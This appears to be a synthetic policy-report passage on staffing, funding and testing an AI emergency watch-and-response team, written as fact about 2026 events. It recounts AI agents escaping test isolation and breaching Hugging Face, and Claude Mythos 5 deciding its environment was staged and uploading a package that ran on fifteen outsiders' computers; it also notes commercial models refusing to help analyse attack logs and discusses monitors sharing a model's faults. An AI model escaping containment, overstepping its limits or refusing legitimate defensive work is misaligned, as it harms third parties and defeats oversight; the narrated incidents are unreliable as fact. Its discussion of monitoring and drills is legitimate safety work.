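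Sentinel was still publishing in early June 2026, and X-Risk Daily, an automated news digest, listed it as a source in September. It is unclear how soon Sentinel picked up the July attack. There would have been nothing for it to find before Hugging Face's announcement on Thursday 16 July. On Sentinel's usual schedule, the next brief was due on Monday 20 July, after OpenAI had begun stopping the runs. Sentinel sometimes publishes faster, as it did when Israel struck Iran, but a weekly brief alone would have missed the four days in which an outside team could have helped most.

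### The part nobody had funded

Sentinel originally planned to act on its warnings as well as publish them. Its *Emergency response team* describes a reserve of nine volunteers who would drop everything in an emergency. Sentinel was looking for independent people, ideally without a regular job, who could switch to a new task quickly, and called them "capable strays". In calm times they would take part in war games or practise on small real emergencies.

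By November 2025 the leaders had concluded that this approach was too limited and wouldn't scale. They now want a system that anyone can join, which would ask volunteers about their skills when they sign up. This was one of several plans for emergency response that had no funding:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Alert system that reaches people by text, phone call or messaging app, including its first year of operation | $130,000 |
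| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year |
| Money that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Three drills | $45,000 |
| Total | $425,000 |

A longer list of volunteers helps only if several of them have the same skill. Suppose each volunteer has a 50% chance of answering at night. With nine volunteers, at least one will almost certainly answer, but if only one understands cloud networks, the team has a 50% chance of reaching that person. If five do, the chance of reaching at least one of them is 97%. An AI team also needs people whom developers and cloud providers will trust with sensitive information, so it should have members sign confidentiality agreements when they join.

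Sentinel had raised about $700,000 of the $1.6 million it wanted, and it cut back on emergency response because money was short. That is understandable, because the brief comes out every Monday while a response arm looks idle for years. But rai and NunoSempere themselves think much of Sentinel's value depends on what happens after it detects a catastrophe. It isn't clear whether anyone has funded the response arm since.

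Subscriptions are unlikely to fund the team. Sentinel's 39 paying subscribers brought in $26,100 a year, less than 9% of its spending, so it depends on donors. Its leaders tell donors that full funding would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by about 0.035 percentage points, with a range of 0.004 to 0.11. They admit that the estimate may be too optimistic, and nobody can check it. Donors don't need to rely on it, because a team that costs $1.6 million a year pays for itself if it prevents one $100 million loss every 62 years.

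### Covering 168 hours a week

A round-the-clock watch needs more people than Sentinel has. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time analyst works about 36 of them:

*people needed for one seat = 168 ÷ 36 = 4.7*

That figure assumes nobody takes time off. If leave, illness and training take up eight weeks a year, it rises to 5.5. Half-hour handovers at the three daily shift changes bring it to 5.9, so staffing one seat takes six people. At the $120,000 Sentinel budgets for an engineer, six people would cost $720,000 a year, or 2.4 times Sentinel's total spending. Having two analysts on duty, so that nobody judges an alarm alone at night, would double the cost.

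A small team should therefore let most members sleep at night. Software monitors the feeds and pages the person on call when a signal crosses a threshold, then pages a backup if that person doesn't answer within 15 minutes. If each of them misses one page in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss one in a hundred. In the earlier example with 10,000 signals a year, the first check raised about 102 alarms. If a third of those come at night and six people share the rota, each person will be woken about six times a year, which seems bearable.

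Paging delays the response slightly. If the first person sleeps through the call and the backup answers, the team loses perhaps half an hour. In the tightest version of the escaped-model example, the team had an hour to spare.

The larger risk is that the software never sends the page. Hugging Face's tools detected parts of the July attack over a weekend, but the warning was slow to reach a person. Automated paging also doesn't cover warnings phoned in by outsiders, such as a police department or a software maintainer, so the team needs a phone number that always reaches whoever is on call.

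### Letting AI sort the signals

Sorting signals with AI makes a small team possible. Sentinel wants to monitor about 100,000 Reddit communities. At 50 cents per community for a shallow reading, a single pass would cost $50,000. Sentinel saves money by having a cheap model read everything and a more expensive one read whatever the first selects.

Even an accurate sorter leaves plenty of work for people. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and identified six, in three incidents, in which Claude had reached the open internet and got into other organisations' systems. A sorter that caught all six and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other runs would produce 147 flags. One analyst spending an hour on each would need about four weeks to check them.

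The team also needs to know how often the sorter rejects important items. Reading a random sample of the rejects is a weak test, because if an analyst reads 200 and finds nothing important, important items could still make up 1.5% of the rejects, or 15,000 in a million. Planting realistic examples in the feed is a better test. If the sorter flags 45 of 50, it probably catches between 78% and 97% of items like them.

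More seriously, the sorter may share a fault with the system it is watching. In one of the incidents Anthropic found, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a software package that ran on fifteen real computers belonging to people outside the test. It had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. A sorter built on the same model might make the same mistake when reading that transcript and file the attack as an exercise. OpenAI's technical report on the July attack includes plans for more monitoring of agents' reasoning, so developers will face this risk too.

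Adding a second sorter from a different developer helps, as long as the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of real signals independently, together they miss 1%. But if the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. The team can use the planted items to measure how much the mistakes overlap, because it knows which ones each sorter should have caught.

Sorters can also stop working when the team most needs them. In July, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face read its attack logs, so it had to use open-source models. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the open-source models but not the refusals. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, every customer lost both models the same day. A watch-and-response team might even have to ask a developer to suspend the model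 that sorts the team's signals. The team should keep a model on its own computers and regularly practise using it on real attack logs.

### Testing a team that rarely sees an emergency

A team could work for years without a real emergency and never learn that it would have missed one. Planted signals can test the analysts as well as the software if outsiders write them and the analysts don't know when they are coming.

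Showing that a team is reliable takes many tests. If a team has a chance *m* of missing each signal, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is *(1 − m)ⁿ*. A team that misses 22% of signals still has a 5% chance of passing 12 monthly tests in a row. To have the same chance of passing 52 weekly tests, it would have to miss fewer than 6%. Weekly tests therefore provide much stronger evidence, although real signals will probably be harder to spot than planted ones.

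A planted test signal must not set off a real alarm, as simulated data did at NORAD in 1979. To prevent this, the team leader could hold a sealed list of the tests. The analyst treats the signal as real and calls the leader, who stops the test before anyone contacts a developer or an official. When a drill involves outsiders, every call should start with the word "exercise".

A year's programme might look like this, though the frequencies are untested suggestions:

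| Test | How often | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Put a planted signal in the normal feed | Weekly | Whether the analyst flags it, and how long that takes |
| Page the person on call without notice, sometimes at night | Monthly | Minutes until someone starts work |
| Call each developer's emergency contact | Every three months | Minutes until the call reaches someone who can pause a run |
| Work through an invented case with the commercial AI tools switched off | Twice a year | Hours to notice, verify, decide and act |
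| Hold a tabletop exercise with officials and developers | Yearly | Decisions that nobody had the authority to make |

Another cheap test is to have two analysts separately rate the same ten past incidents and see how often they disagree. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology gave a level 2 rating on its own warning scale to the Hugging Face attack, the incidents Anthropic found and the UK AI Security Institute's July test. It also linked the UK test to three indicators: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The written scale treats three indicators in a single case as a sign of level 4. If the institute that designed the scale can give a rating two levels below one of its written conditions, two tired analysts could easily disagree about a case.

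Tabletop exercises test a different weakness, which is that most of the people who must act don't work for the team. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise the institute held in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played US agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab. They then received signs of foreign interference and weak points in infrastructure, and hints that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it.

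The institute held a second exercise in June 2025. It concluded from both exercises that monitoring and response lag well behind what current models can do, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that there was a real gap in people's understanding of the consequences. These conclusions are believable, but the evidence is fairly weak because they were published without timings or scores, and the exercises were meant to test an assumption that the institute's own working group already held. If the organisers had recorded how long participants took to agree on who was in charge, a later exercise could show whether anything had improved.

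Other exercises have involved people closer to real decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. A team would have to call people like these at night. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises, held with companies and foreign partners before any of these, that gathered material for the agency's January 2025 playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents. An exercise is more likely to change something if the organisers have to turn what they learn into written instructions.

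### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest part of a team's work to score, because they can be about ordinary events that happen every month. The usual measure is the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and perfect foresight scores 0.

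Sentinel's score in November 2025 was 0.1777, about what a forecaster would get by giving every prediction a 77% probability and being right 77% of the time. As rai and NunoSempere acknowledge, it's unclear what to compare this with, because Sentinel doesn't choose its questions by difficulty. A score of 0.18 would be poor on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise, but excellent on hard ones, such as who will win close elections.

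They suggest comparing it with scores on AI questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website, or with the records of individual forecasters. Those comparisons have the same problem unless everyone answered the same questions at about the same time. If they did, the team could calculate:

*skill = 1 − (team's score ÷ comparison score)*

If a prediction market had scored 0.20 on Sentinel's questions, Sentinel's skill would be 0.11, a modest improvement over the market. If the market had scored 0.15, the skill would be −0.18, and readers would have done better to follow the market.

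The Brier score, where lower is better, also works badly for rare emergencies. Suppose a team examines 1,000 signals, two of them real. A forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0020. Another who gives the two real emergencies 90% and everything else 5% scores 0.0025, which is worse, even though only this forecaster would have warned anyone. The team should use the Brier score for its everyday forecasts, and judge its alarms by how many planted emergencies it caught and how many needless calls it made.

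### Government, developer or independent body?

A team inside a developer can read the logs and may be able to pause a run itself. Only such a team could have noticed the July agents before they reached Hugging Face. But it would be judging its colleagues' work, and stopping a test may delay a product. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their isolation in late May and let the evaluation run. This may have been an honest mistake, but outsiders can't easily tell. OpenAI is now centralising its incident response, so one group's warning should be less likely to get lost. But even a very good in-house team sees only one company, and couldn't have known that Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

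A government team can receive the reports that developers must file, and it works close to the officials who have legal powers. It can also be open about its own failures. The UK AI Security Institute ran the July test in which AI agents took 17 unauthorised actions, 15 of them by Claude Mythos 5, and published an account that the Institute for Security and Technology considers the most thorough of that summer's disclosures. The main danger is that managers or ministers will silence the team's alerts, as Canadian managers silenced GPHIN's. A national team may also struggle to get frank answers from a foreign company.

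An independent team can publish without a minister's approval and compare evidence from rival companies. Sentinel tries to be credible to both political parties. About half of its forecasters lean left and half lean right, and its leaders think this gives its warnings more weight. But independent teams see only what others choose to show them. METR's review of the July attack, for example, covered a limited set of questions and didn't fully investigate the causes.

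Where to house the team depends mostly on its access to developers' information. If every frontier developer will sign an agreement to share urgent evidence and provide a contact who can pause a run, an independent body seems best, because it can connect incidents that no single company can. Without those agreements, it would be like Sentinel, useful for public harms but unable to detect a model's escape, and a government team with a legal right to information would be better. In either case, developers need their own monitoring, because outside warnings can't replace staff who read the logs.

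Whichever organization hosts the team, the analyst on duty should be able to send a first alert without the host's permission. The team also needs funding that the host can't withdraw after an embarrassing warning. One option is a compulsory levy on large developers, fixed for several years. A $1.6 million annual budget split equally among eight companies would cost each $200,000 a year, or 0.04% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Voluntary gifts from the same companies would raise the same money but give each company a reason to expect gentler treatment from the team.
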